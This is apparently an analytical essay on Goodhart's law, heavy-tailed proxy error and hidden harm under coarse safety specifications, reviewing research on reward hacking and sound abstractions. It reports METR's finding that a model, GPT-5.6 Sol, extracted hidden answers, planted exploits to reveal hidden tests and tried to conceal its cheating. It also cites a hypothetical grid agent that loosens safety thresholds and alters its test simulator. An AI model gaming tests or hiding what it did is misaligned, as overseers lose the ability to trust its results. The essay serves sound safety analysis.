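How far the regressional form can go depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in the tails of the distributions. A normal quantity exceeds its mean by six standard deviations about once in a billion draws, and larger deviations quickly become far rarer. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. For example, under a power law in which that chance falls as $1/x^3$, a value twice as extreme is only eight times as rare.

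*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang select the top fraction $\alpha$ of candidates ranked by $M$ and study what happens as $\alpha$ shrinks. In most of their results, $\xi$ is independent of $G$. We can read $M$ as task value, $G$ as net value and $\xi$ as hidden harm.

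If net value and hidden harm are both normally distributed, stronger selection keeps raising the net value of the chosen plan. The correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If net value has an upper limit and hidden harm follows an exponential distribution, net value rises and then levels off. If hidden harm follows a power law instead, net value rises and then falls back to the level of a plan picked at random.

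That fall comes from a property of power laws. When a quantity that follows a power law exceeds some level, it does so on average by an amount proportional to that level. A plan with low net value needs more hidden harm to reach the selection threshold than a plan with high net value does, so it tends to overshoot the threshold by more. The very highest scores therefore go disproportionately to the worse plans.

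Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for a wider class of distributions. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its average without selection as the minimum score for selection rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

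Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. For normal variables in which $G$ has a larger variance than $\xi$, they find that above a high threshold $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m,$$

where $a$ is the variance of $G$, $b$ the variance of $\xi$ and $c$ their covariance. The remaining part of the score, $\frac{b+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$, is hidden harm. Take $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. With $c = 0$, a fifth of a very high score is hidden harm. With $c = -1$, none of it is, and this is the case $r = 0$. With $c = -1.5$, hidden harm falls as scores rise. So the sign of $b + c$ plays the same role as the sign of $r$.

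They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large discrepancies tend to go with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum. Oddly, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, because of the particular way they tie the two quantities together. In a still worse example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the discrepancy always has mean zero and the same small variance, but its tail is thickest for the worst candidates, and the expected goal falls without limit. These examples prove that such outcomes are possible but don't show that they are common.

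| Net value | Hidden harm | Expected net value as pressure grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising |
| Has an upper limit | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Has an upper limit | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to that of a random plan |
| Exponential | Power law, largest for the worst plans | Falls to its minimum |
| No lower limit | Tail thickest for the worst plans | Falls without limit |

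The papers use "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when the goal falls to its minimum, and benign when the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum.

How much selection is safe depends heavily on the tail. Suppose measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law results suggest that taking fewer than the top 14% can already be counterproductive. By their rule of thumb for normal distributions, one could select about one candidate in 50 billion before the correlation becomes too weak to be useful. But heavy tails don't always cause trouble early. In one of their examples, where both goal and discrepancy follow power laws, selection becomes harmful only at about one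 candidate in four million.

### What a heavy tail of hidden harm would look like

A heavy tail would mean that nearly all passing plans do little hidden harm and a few do an enormous amount. Suppose savings across water plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1 million. One candidate in 10,000 also skips the chemical that stops lead pipes from corroding, which saves a further $10 million and poisons many people. The world model has no variable for lead, so such a plan passes. If the candidates include one, the optimizer will almost certainly pick it, since even the best of a million ordinary plans saves only about $4.9 million more than average.

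A planner that compares 1,000 candidates has about a 10% chance of meeting such a plan. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. An auditor who inspected 1,000 random passing plans would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The correlation between savings and hidden harm across all plans is only about 0.1, and for the best of a million plans the formula for normal variables would predict about 0.5% of the harm that one such plan does. The actual expected harm is nearly all of it, about 200 times more. (Harm with only two possible values isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but it behaves that way over the range that matters.)

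An optimizer could therefore look safe during years of moderate use and become dangerous after an upgrade that only made it search more. In the normal case, by contrast, a thousandfold increase in search raised hidden harm by half.

How heavy the tail can be depends on the type of hidden harm. If the harm is hidden by its uneven distribution across districts, Markov's inequality implies that at most 20 districts can have harmful water, however hard the planner searches. The specification sets no such limit on harms it omits, such as lead.

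Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance which tail they face, because nobody can write down the true goal and measure how far the objective departs from it. They add that the departure can grow along many dimensions that the objective leaves open, conclude that the harmful regime is a plausible default, and call for a limit on optimization. But not knowing the tail isn't evidence that it is heavy. A sum of many small independent departures would be close to normal, so having many open dimensions is not enough to produce a heavy tail unless a single departure can be much larger than all the others.

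El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback loops can make the plan that scores best on a measure do badly on the goal. They simulated a recommender system whose suggestions gradually change what the user likes, and scored 100,000 versions of it with a measure that underestimated this effect. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the measure got 986 on the goal, while the best version got 56,539. They call this evidence suggestive, not compelling. The measure was also based on a wrong assumption about the user, so this case is closer to a wrong world model than to a coarse one.

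Kwa and colleagues provide a little evidence from real AI systems. They examined reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts written by a small chat model. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also ran an adversarial search for text with extremely high scores, and found none high enough for a model to gain much by producing it occasionally. These results are mildly reassuring about those reward models, but Kwa and colleagues could observe only the total score. They regard a light-tailed score as a strong sign, but not proof, that the error is also light-tailed, and they expect that in practice the errors are not independent of true quality.

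## The argument that optimizers select plans with hidden harm

Picking the best of many plans can raise hidden harm or lower it. The argument for expecting a rise has five premises.

1. Some harm depends on details that the world model leaves out.
2. Passing plans differ in how much of that harm they do.
3. Avoiding the harm costs task value.
4. The optimizer's search reaches the plans that skip this cost, and it takes even small gains.
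5. Nothing else, such as training or human oversight, penalizes those plans.

The conclusion is that the optimizer's plan does more hidden harm than a baseline plan that meets the same bound. All five premises hold in the version of the water example where the cheapest plan gives 160,000 people harmful water to save 0.8% of the bill.

Premises 1 and 2 fail if the bound is tight enough. For water, a limit below 0.5 on the mean would be tight enough. The other three premises depend on costs, the search, and whatever else shapes the optimizer's choice.

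### Why a tiny gain is enough

Premise 3 needs a more exact statement. The optimizer picks from the top of the ranking, so it doesn't matter what avoiding harm costs among mediocre plans. Let $F(h)$ be the highest task value that a passing plan can reach with hidden harm of at most $h$:

$$F(h) = \max\{V(p) : p \in P,\ H(p) \le h\}.$$

Raising $h$ only adds plans to choose from, so $F$ never falls as $h$ rises. Write $V_{\max}$ for the highest task value among all passing plans. Premise 3 then amounts to

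$$F(H(b)) < V_{\max}.$$

In words, every passing plan whose hidden harm $H$ is no greater than that of the baseline $b$ scores below the best score, $V_{\max}$. So if the optimizer finds a passing plan $p^*$ that scores $V_{\max}$, then $H(p^*) > H(b)$ and the relocation of harm is positive.

This proof works however small the gap is. In that example, the cheapest plan costs 5,205.8 and the even plan costs 5,247.5. A third plan leaves 49 units, which is harmless, in each of the 20 districts where treatment costs most, 20 units in the next district and none elsewhere. The mean is still 10, nobody drinks harmful water, and the bill is 5,207.7. The planner could therefore get about 95% of the saving without harming anyone. The cheapest plan harms 160,000 people to save the remaining 1.9, which is less than 0.04% of the bill.

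One could argue that premise 3 holds almost automatically. Requiring a plan to do no more hidden harm than the baseline adds a constraint, which can't raise the best achievable score and leaves it unchanged only if one of the best plans already satisfies it. A plan may have thousands of details, and it would be quite a coincidence if the highest-scoring combination of them were also safe.

However, the same cause often makes a plan both cheap and safe. For example, a utility that repairs its leaking mains loses less water and lets in fewer contaminants. The baseline matters too, because an optimized plan is less likely to do more hidden harm than a baseline that already does a lot. Premise 3 is most plausible when the people who made the baseline took care over details that the specification leaves out, since that care probably added to the baseline's cost.

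### Objectives that mention only some of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how far an optimizer will push a trade-off. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ on the state $s$. The function $C$ also rises with every attribute, so improving any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a *proxy*, an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits the others. The robot then changes the world gradually, through feasible states, towards the highest possible proxy value.

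Their first theorem is that if the world settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum. Suppose one of them were above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the robot would not have stopped where it did.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. If the worst possible level of an unmentioned attribute is still tolerable, the person may lose little.

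They illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers value four things equally: advertising income, meaningful interactions between users, variety of content, and the community's well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. If no value can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of the first two, the system ends with 7.07 for each of those and zero for the other two. The total is 14.1, whereas an equal split would give 5 for each and a total of 20.

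| Attributes in the proxy | Final values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Two | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Three | 5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

Switching the system on can leave the designers worse or better off, depending on the attributes' starting values. If the four attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, their total falls from 18 to 14.1. If each starts at 2, the total rises from 8 to 14.1, so optimizing the incomplete proxy is much better than leaving the system off.

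The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be *compact* (closed and bounded), so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. When this holds, optimizing any proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When the compactness condition does not hold, a robot can optimize some proxy completely while utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

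The proof resembles the first one. By compactness, one of the feasible states worth at least $u$ has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can still lower an unmentioned attribute and raise a mentioned one. The resulting proxy value is higher than that of any state worth at least $u$, so the robot's final state must be worth less than $u$.

A small example shows the difference the condition makes. Suppose a person values two attributes $x$ and $y$ equally, both start at zero, and the proxy mentions only $x$. Under the constraint $e^x + e^y \le 2$, $x$ can never exceed about 0.69, however far the robot lowers $y$. With a floor of −5 for $y$, the total $x + y$ ends at −4.31, and with a floor of −10 it ends at −9.31. Under the constraint $x + y \le 0$, the robot gains a full unit of $x$ for each unit of $y$ it gives up, so the total stays at zero and the person loses nothing.

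Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if each additional unit of resources put into an attribute adds less utility than the one before. Such diminishing returns are common. Their example shows only a limited loss, though. A sum of squares rises again below zero, so pushing variety below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. The total would stay at 14.1 even if the floors were far lower.

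### From a proxy to a coarse bound

The theorems are about proxies, which rank plans, so they don't apply directly to a safety specification, which filters them. But we can treat money saved as the proxy's only attribute and protection against each harm as an attribute the proxy omits. If the specification doesn't cover lead, a plan that stops protecting the pipes still passes and saves money. The proof of the first theorem then works unchanged, and the planner ends up spending nothing on protection against lead.

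The proof requires that the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute and stay in a permitted state. If the cleanliness of the water in each of the 100 districts counts as a separate attribute, the bound on the mean prevents this once the mean is exactly 10, because the planner can't let one district get dirtier unless another gets cleaner. Whether such a swap saves money depends on the treatment costs. When the even plan is the cheapest, every district stays far from its floor, which is untreated water.

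The first theorem therefore supports the five-premise argument for omitted harm, but it doesn't cover cases where the bound leaves only the distribution free. Even for omitted harm, the model assumes a trade-off between avoiding harm and task value, because every attribute uses up resources. The theorem shows what an optimizer does if this trade-off exists, but it isn't evidence that the trade-off usually exists.

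### Effort that follows the evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to derive the trade-off from axioms that, in their view, no alignment researcher could deny. The quality of an AI agent's work has several dimensions. Any evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are. The agent responds to the evaluation, since otherwise training it would be pointless. And the agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions. (A fifth axiom concerns tools.)

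The paper models the agent with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goals, drives its behaviour. If an unmeasured dimension matters to the designer with weight $w$, the agent gives it a weight of only $(1-\lambda)w$. For a measured dimension, it adds $\lambda$ times that dimension's weight in the evaluation. The paper proves that no unmeasured dimension receives more effort than it would in the ideal division of effort, and that overall quality falls short of the ideal.

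Suppose two dimensions are equally important, but the evaluation measures only one. Quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is limited to 100.

| $\lambda$ | Effort on the measured dimension | Effort on the unmeasured dimension | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

This result depends on the fixed budget. Without it, the agent could put more effort into the unmeasured dimension without giving up anything, and it would do so for any $\lambda$ below 1, because it gives that dimension some weight when choosing. A finite budget seems undeniable, but the model also assumes, outside its axioms, that effort spent on one dimension improves only that dimension. Wang and Huang acknowledge that careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence, so effort on measured qualities could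 also improve unmeasured ones. They argue that this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as the overlap is imperfect for some unmeasured dimension.

They also compare the agent with an ideal division of effort, which is a much more demanding standard than a baseline plan. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the unmeasured dimension gets a fifth of the budget. An agent with a budget of 100 allocates 20 to it, as much as a perfectly conscientious agent with a budget of 40. If the budget grows to 400, the unmeasured dimension gets 80. So an agent can put less effort into the unmeasured dimension than the ideal requires and still do better on it than the ordinary system it replaces. The theorem shows that effort is misallocated, but to show that harm is relocated, one would also have to know what the baseline achieves.

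Wang and Huang's fifth axiom leads to a more worrying prediction about premise 1, which says that the model leaves out harmful detail. Each tool that an agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluator who checks each tool separately covers at most about 18% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 2% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Their result does not separate dimensions that could hurt someone from those that could not, and a few of the 5,050 may account for nearly all the danger.

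### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Premise 4 is that the search reaches the harmful plans. In an extreme version of this, a thought experiment in AI safety imagines people choosing among possible future worlds by inspecting each one. A *siren world* looks irresistible on inspection but conceals terrible suffering. An evil AI could design such a world, but a wide enough search will also find terrible worlds that pass inspection, because any inspection is far simpler than a whole world. A *marketing world* is chosen, without any deliberate deception, because everything in it serves to impress the inspector, which probably leaves little room for anything else.

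More search makes it more likely that the chosen world is a siren world. Suppose one candidate world in 1,000 is good, one in a million is a siren world that outscores every good one, and the rest are worthless. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates is a good world about 99% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 10 million is almost certainly a siren world. The thought experiment therefore supports limiting the search, or accepting any world that seems good enough.

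Critics objected that this conclusion needs an unstated assumption. The world with the highest inspection score will rarely be the best one, but it need not be worse than average. If score and real quality are unrelated among the worlds that pass, the top-scoring world is on average as good as a randomly chosen one. People designed the inspection to detect good worlds, so one would expect the top-scoring world to be better than that. A narrower search does worse only if something makes higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring worlds.

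The defence was that such a conflict does exist, because resources spent on scoring well can't be used for other things. A world that produces as many bananas as possible probably has no apples. So the dispute comes back to premise 3. The critics are right that the reach of the search isn't enough on its own, as the correlation formula also implies.

One of the critics' points applies less well to a planner under a coarse bound, because the critics could assume that the score was at least an attempt to measure quality. Money saved on water treatment was never meant to measure public health, so a high score gives no reason for optimism about the details. The bound on the mean was meant to measure safety, but every passing plan meets it, and the planner gains nothing by staying well within it.

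Premise 4 requires much less than a search of all possible futures, which nobody can do. With a constant cost per unit in each district, the water problem is a linear program, which ordinary software has been able to solve exactly for decades. Such software would immediately find the plan that harms 160,000 people.

### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument that capable search is dangerous. In its model, a designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for every outcome, and an agent maximizes a proxy reward that contains limited information about the true reward. The agent learns how the world works before it acts.

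In this argument, performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $t$ that lies between the performance of two ignorant agents. The first knows nothing about the world, so it does no good but little damage. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The second understands the world perfectly but doesn't know the right objective, so it maximizes an arbitrary one. It would rearrange everything, and almost any such rearrangement is bad for people.

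Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward, in bits, that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{a}\left[t\log_2\frac{t}{q} + (1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-q}\right].$$

Here $q$ is slightly above the average true reward from optimizing an arbitrary objective, with a margin that allows for how much that reward varies. The *attainability* $a$ is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and naming one safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to contain something like a list of about $1/a$ alternatives.

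The bound varies widely with $q$ and $a$. With $t = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $a$ equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. If $q$ is as small as $2^{-1000}$ and $a$ is one in a billion, it is about 62 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues consider still more extreme cases, suggesting that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

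The theorem has two strong conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. The rewards must also be independent of which outcomes are attainable. The first condition fails in the water example, since anyone who knows that 50 units per litre is harmful also knows that 51 is.

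Marklund and colleagues relax this condition by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and different cells are independent. They argue that the bound can stay just as large, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, which would make a whole cell no easier to reach than one of its members. This argument depends on the size of the cells. A rule such as "no district at 50 units or more" covers an enormous number of outcomes, and a competent planner can nearly always reach one of them. Attainability is then close to 1, and the bound shrinks to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues accept that neither version of the condition is likely to hold exactly and leave other forms of generalization to future work.

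Marklund and colleagues give an example that fits the problem of coarse bounds better than the theorem does. An agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its objective counts outages and rewards passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so outages become rarer while the risk of one catastrophic blackout grows. The outage count remains correct throughout. (The agent also alters the simulator to pass the tests, but that is tampering, which is a separate problem.) A designer could forbid any particular trick after learning of it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many to list in advance.

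They also prove a result about weaker optimization, in which the agent is penalized for moving away from the best policies available without any knowledge of the world, rather than simply picking the policy with the highest proxy reward. However few bits the proxy contains, some proxy and some degree of optimization pressure do better than those starting policies, unless the policies are always equally good. A little search with a crude objective can thus be useful even when unlimited search with the same objective is disastrous. The theorem establishes that a useful level of optimization exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

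### A model that found ways around its tests

Trained AI models already find strategies that evaluators did not intend. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship, on software tasks. METR defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. It detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

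The cheating made it impossible to say how capable the model was. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Buntz (2026) reports three estimates in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. If METR treated cheating attempts as failures, which is its normal rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it discarded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counted them as successes, the horizon exceeded 270 hours, which is outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

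The gap between the lowest and highest figures is still informative, because an evaluator who checked only whether each submission passed would have credited the model with a horizon more than 20 times longer than METR's normal rule does. Disallowed strategies greatly improved the model's result on this coarse measure, and the model found them without being told about them, so the evidence fits premises 3 and 4. But it concerns broken test rules, which hurt nobody, and it comes from one model on one set of tasks. METR also notes that the prompts in its agent software can affect how often a model cheats, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication.

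The strength of a search is also getting harder to judge. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. An engineer who relies on a planner being too weak to find the harmful plans may therefore have no good way to check whether it is.

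### What else could hold the optimizer back

Premise 5 says that nothing else penalizes the harmful plans, and sometimes a very weak penalty is enough to make it false. Suppose the optimizer maximizes

$$V(p) - v\,H(p),$$

where $v$ is the price that it puts on a unit of hidden harm. It then accepts extra harm only if it gains more than $v$ in task value for each unit.

If one unit of cost in the water example is $1,000, the total cost is about $5.2 million. Compared with the cheapest harmless plan, giving untreated water to the most expensive district saves $220, or 2.2 cents for each of its 10,000 residents, and doing so in any other district saves less. A planner that valued one person's safe water at three cents would harm nobody. If unit costs differed ten times as much between districts, it would need to value it at more than 22 cents. The planner must value safe water more highly when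 the harm comes from leaving out an expensive protection. If leaving out the chemical that stops pipes from corroding saves $10 million and poisons 100,000 people, the planner will include it only if it values each person's safe water at more than $100.

A model that has picked up some broader human values during training might easily value avoiding the harm at more than the few cents needed to switch it to a harmless plan, even if those values are badly out of proportion. In Wang and Huang's model, concern for the designer's real goals has a more gradual effect. Effort on the unmeasured dimension rises from 1% of the budget to 20% as $\lambda$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The water planner switches completely from harmful to harmless plans over a narrow range of prices, because many harmless plans cost almost the same as the best one. Premise 5 is therefore fragile when the gain from harm is small.

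But the learned values have to be about the right thing, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one way they may not be. Developers often teach a model what people want by showing people two short sequences of behaviour and recording which they prefer. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. The standard method assumes that people judge only what happens within the sequence, but they also consider what it will lead to, so the learned reward mixes means with ends.

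In one example, an agent earns 20 points for reaching a goal. On the way it must pass through an intermediate stage with a reward of −1, and after each success it needs about 100 steps on average to get back to that stage. The best policy is to keep pursuing the goal, which earns about 0.19 points per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate stage +1 instead of −1, because people rightly see it as progress. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 1 point per step, while pursuing the goal earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

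Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even slightly mixing means and ends has this effect, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They expect similar trouble wherever the truly rewarding states are rare and a useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. There is no general theorem yet. Hidden harm could arise this way if a planner learned to value something that normally protects people, such as the number of water inspections, and pursued it without protecting anyone.

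Some training practices can also limit optimization pressure. Marklund and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that developers often penalize a language model for drifting far from its original version and stop training before it has fully optimized the reward. These practices don't target any particular harm, so they probably hold back useful changes along with harmful ones. And if the training reward depends only on the coarse state, further training does not teach the model to avoid hidden harm.

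Human oversight can still limit the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person observes the world at regular intervals and can then change the proxy or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately, because the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one before the person reacts. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes, the person can secure steady gains by updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use.

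The person in this model sees the whole state, including the attributes the proxy leaves out. But an overseer who receives only the regional mean may never learn about the districts with harmful water, however often they intervene. Washington's officials, for example, needed a separate rule to find the lead in the water.

Oversight is harder still if the optimizer interferes with it. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning, which most overseers of a planner would not have. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model tried to hide what it had done after exploiting bugs and extracting solutions. METR could count only the cheating it detected, so the true rate may have been higher.

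## Why coarse bounds often do limit fine detail

The argument that optimizers select plans with hidden harm assumes that some harm depends on details the world model leaves out, and that plans that pass the specification differ in how much of that harm they do. People who trust coarse bounds have good reasons to think that one or the other of these premises is often false. Modellers can build the coarse model to allow for the worst that the missing details could do. Or, because of how the physical world works, the details may make little difference once we know the coarse state. In either case, a stronger search gives the optimizer very little extra room to do harm, because all passing plans are about equally safe.

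### Allowing for the worst case

A model that allows for everything the detailed system can do is a sound abstraction, which Dalrymple and colleagues define with a short formula. Let $f$ be the dynamics of the detailed system, which give the probabilities of what happens next from each fine state. Let $g$ be the dynamics of the coarse model, and let $a$ be the relation that links each fine state to its coarse state. The abstraction is sound if

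$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g.$$

Each side reads from left to right. On the left, the detailed system takes one step, and then we translate the result into coarse terms. On the right, we translate first, and then the coarse model takes one step. The symbol $\preceq$ means that every outcome the left side can produce is also possible on the right.

For example, a coarse model might track only whether a treatment plant is working or broken. Its "working" state merges two fine states. A plant with a good filter has a 1% chance of breaking down each day, and one with a worn filter has a 4% chance. The model doesn't record which filter the plant has, so it gives the daily chance of a breakdown as a range from 1% to 4%.

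A model of this kind is an *interval Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a decision-maker picks an action in each state, and the state and action fix the probability of each possible next state. The interval version replaces each probability with a range. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to reason about such models, as a game against an opponent called "nature". The decision-maker picks the actions, nature picks the least favourable probabilities within the ranges, and the guarantee is what the decision-maker can secure against nature.

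Let $W_k$ be the worst-case chance that the plant breaks down within $k$ days, with $W_0 = 0$. Then

$$W_k = \max_{0.01 \le p \le 0.04} \big[\,p + (1-p)\,W_{k-1}\,\big].$$

The expression in brackets grows with $p$, so the worst case is a 4% breakdown chance every day, which gives $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 33.5%, over ten days. The real plant's chance of breaking down is between 1% and 4% each day, so by the same formula its chance over $k$ days can never exceed $W_k$. The true chance over ten days is 9.6% if the filter stays good and 22.5% if it wears out halfway through. The bound covers every pattern of wear, including one that a planner causes to save money.

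A model that used an average would not have this property. Suppose a third of the filters are worn in a normal year, so the average daily chance of a breakdown is 2%, or 18.3% over ten days. If the specification allows 20%, every plan passes. A planner could then stop replacing filters, which would raise the true chance to 33.5%. The interval model would have rejected that plan in advance.

*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) puts an optimizer inside a guarantee of this kind. It first uses an interval model to find a set of control policies that each satisfy the specification with at least a chosen probability. A second algorithm then searches this set for the best-performing behaviour. In one example, a simulated car must reach a goal region without entering forbidden areas while using as little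 control effort as possible. As in the water example, one step filters the options and the other ranks them. The second algorithm works with a simplified model of the car, but its errors can't break the guarantee, because every policy in the set already satisfies it. In the paper's experiments, the method achieved better control performance than methods that compute a single policy, with only a small loss in the guaranteed probability.

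### Where the ranges come from

The guarantee depends on getting the ranges right, and a coarse state can contain infinitely many fine states. Modellers who know the system's equations can calculate the extremes. Those who have only observations must assume something about the fine states they did not observe.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) builds ranges from noisy observations of a system with unknown equations. The ranges hold, with a stated level of confidence, throughout each region of fine states that the model merges. But the method assumes a known limit on how quickly the system's behaviour changes between nearby fine states (a Lipschitz bound), and that the coordinates of the next state are independent of one another given the current state. *DARSY* (2026), a tool for similar problems, tracks only a limited set of next regions for each state and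 action. It sends everything else to a "sink" state that never counts as a success, so this shortcut can only lower the computed chance of satisfying the specification.

A wrong assumption about the fine states makes the abstraction unsound. If some filters had unnoticed hairline cracks and a 50% chance of failing each day, the range from 1% to 4% would be wrong, and so would the proof. A sound abstraction therefore covers every compatible fine state that the modellers' assumptions allow, but not necessarily others.

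Soundness also covers only harms that can be described with the coarse variables. The water planner's model is a sound abstraction because it tracks the mean concentration over 100 districts and predicts it perfectly. Yet the cheapest plan gives 160,000 people harmful water. The filter example worked because the omitted detail eventually changed something the model tracked.

Engineers can go further by defining a harm on the fine state and counting a coarse state as unsafe if any compatible fine state is harmful. In the water example, a mean of 10 would then count as unsafe, and the planner would have to keep the mean below 0.5. No plan that passes could cause that harm, so the second premise would be false for it. This method works only for harms that someone has thought to define. It would not have protected Washington's residents from lead if the fine description had also included only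 the concentrations of disinfection byproducts.

### When a sound bound is too loose

A bound that covers the worst case may reject good plans. A limit of 20% on breakdowns within ten days would rule out running the plant at all, even with a good filter, because the coarse model's worst case is 33.5%.

Some of this looseness comes from cases that can't occur. Suppose the plant can run fast or slow. One type of filter has a 4% chance of failing on a fast day and 1% on a slow day, and the other type has the reverse. Over one fast day and one slow day, either filter has about a 5.0% chance of failing. The interval model merges the two types and lets nature choose the failure probability separately each day, so its bound is about 7.8%, as if the filter had changed type overnight. Suilen and colleagues call a set of uncertain probabilities rectangular when nature can make these choices separately.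 Dropping the links between the choices enlarges the set, so the bound stays sound but becomes looser.

Several methods tighten such bounds. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) uses a richer type of model and obtains tighter bounds than interval models. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (2024) bounds the probability of moving to clusters of regions as well as to single ones, which also makes the guarantees less conservative. Modellers can also split a coarse state in two. For example, if the plant's model tracked the filter's condition, the worst case for a good filter would be 9.6%, and the plan would pass as long as someone kept the filter in good condition.

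In a debate with Dalrymple, a critic doubted that model checking could work for a world model at all, arguing that the model would have too many states to check exhaustively, so any guarantee would depend on the quality of the coarse-graining. Dalrymple agreed that coarse-graining is essential, that AI systems would probably learn most of it, and that tighter bounds require more computation. But he maintained that a finite computation can produce a bound that is sound for a model with infinitely many states. If the bound were too loose to justify confidence in a proposed policy, nobody would release the policy, and the project would fail to produce anything useful but would not cause a catastrophe.

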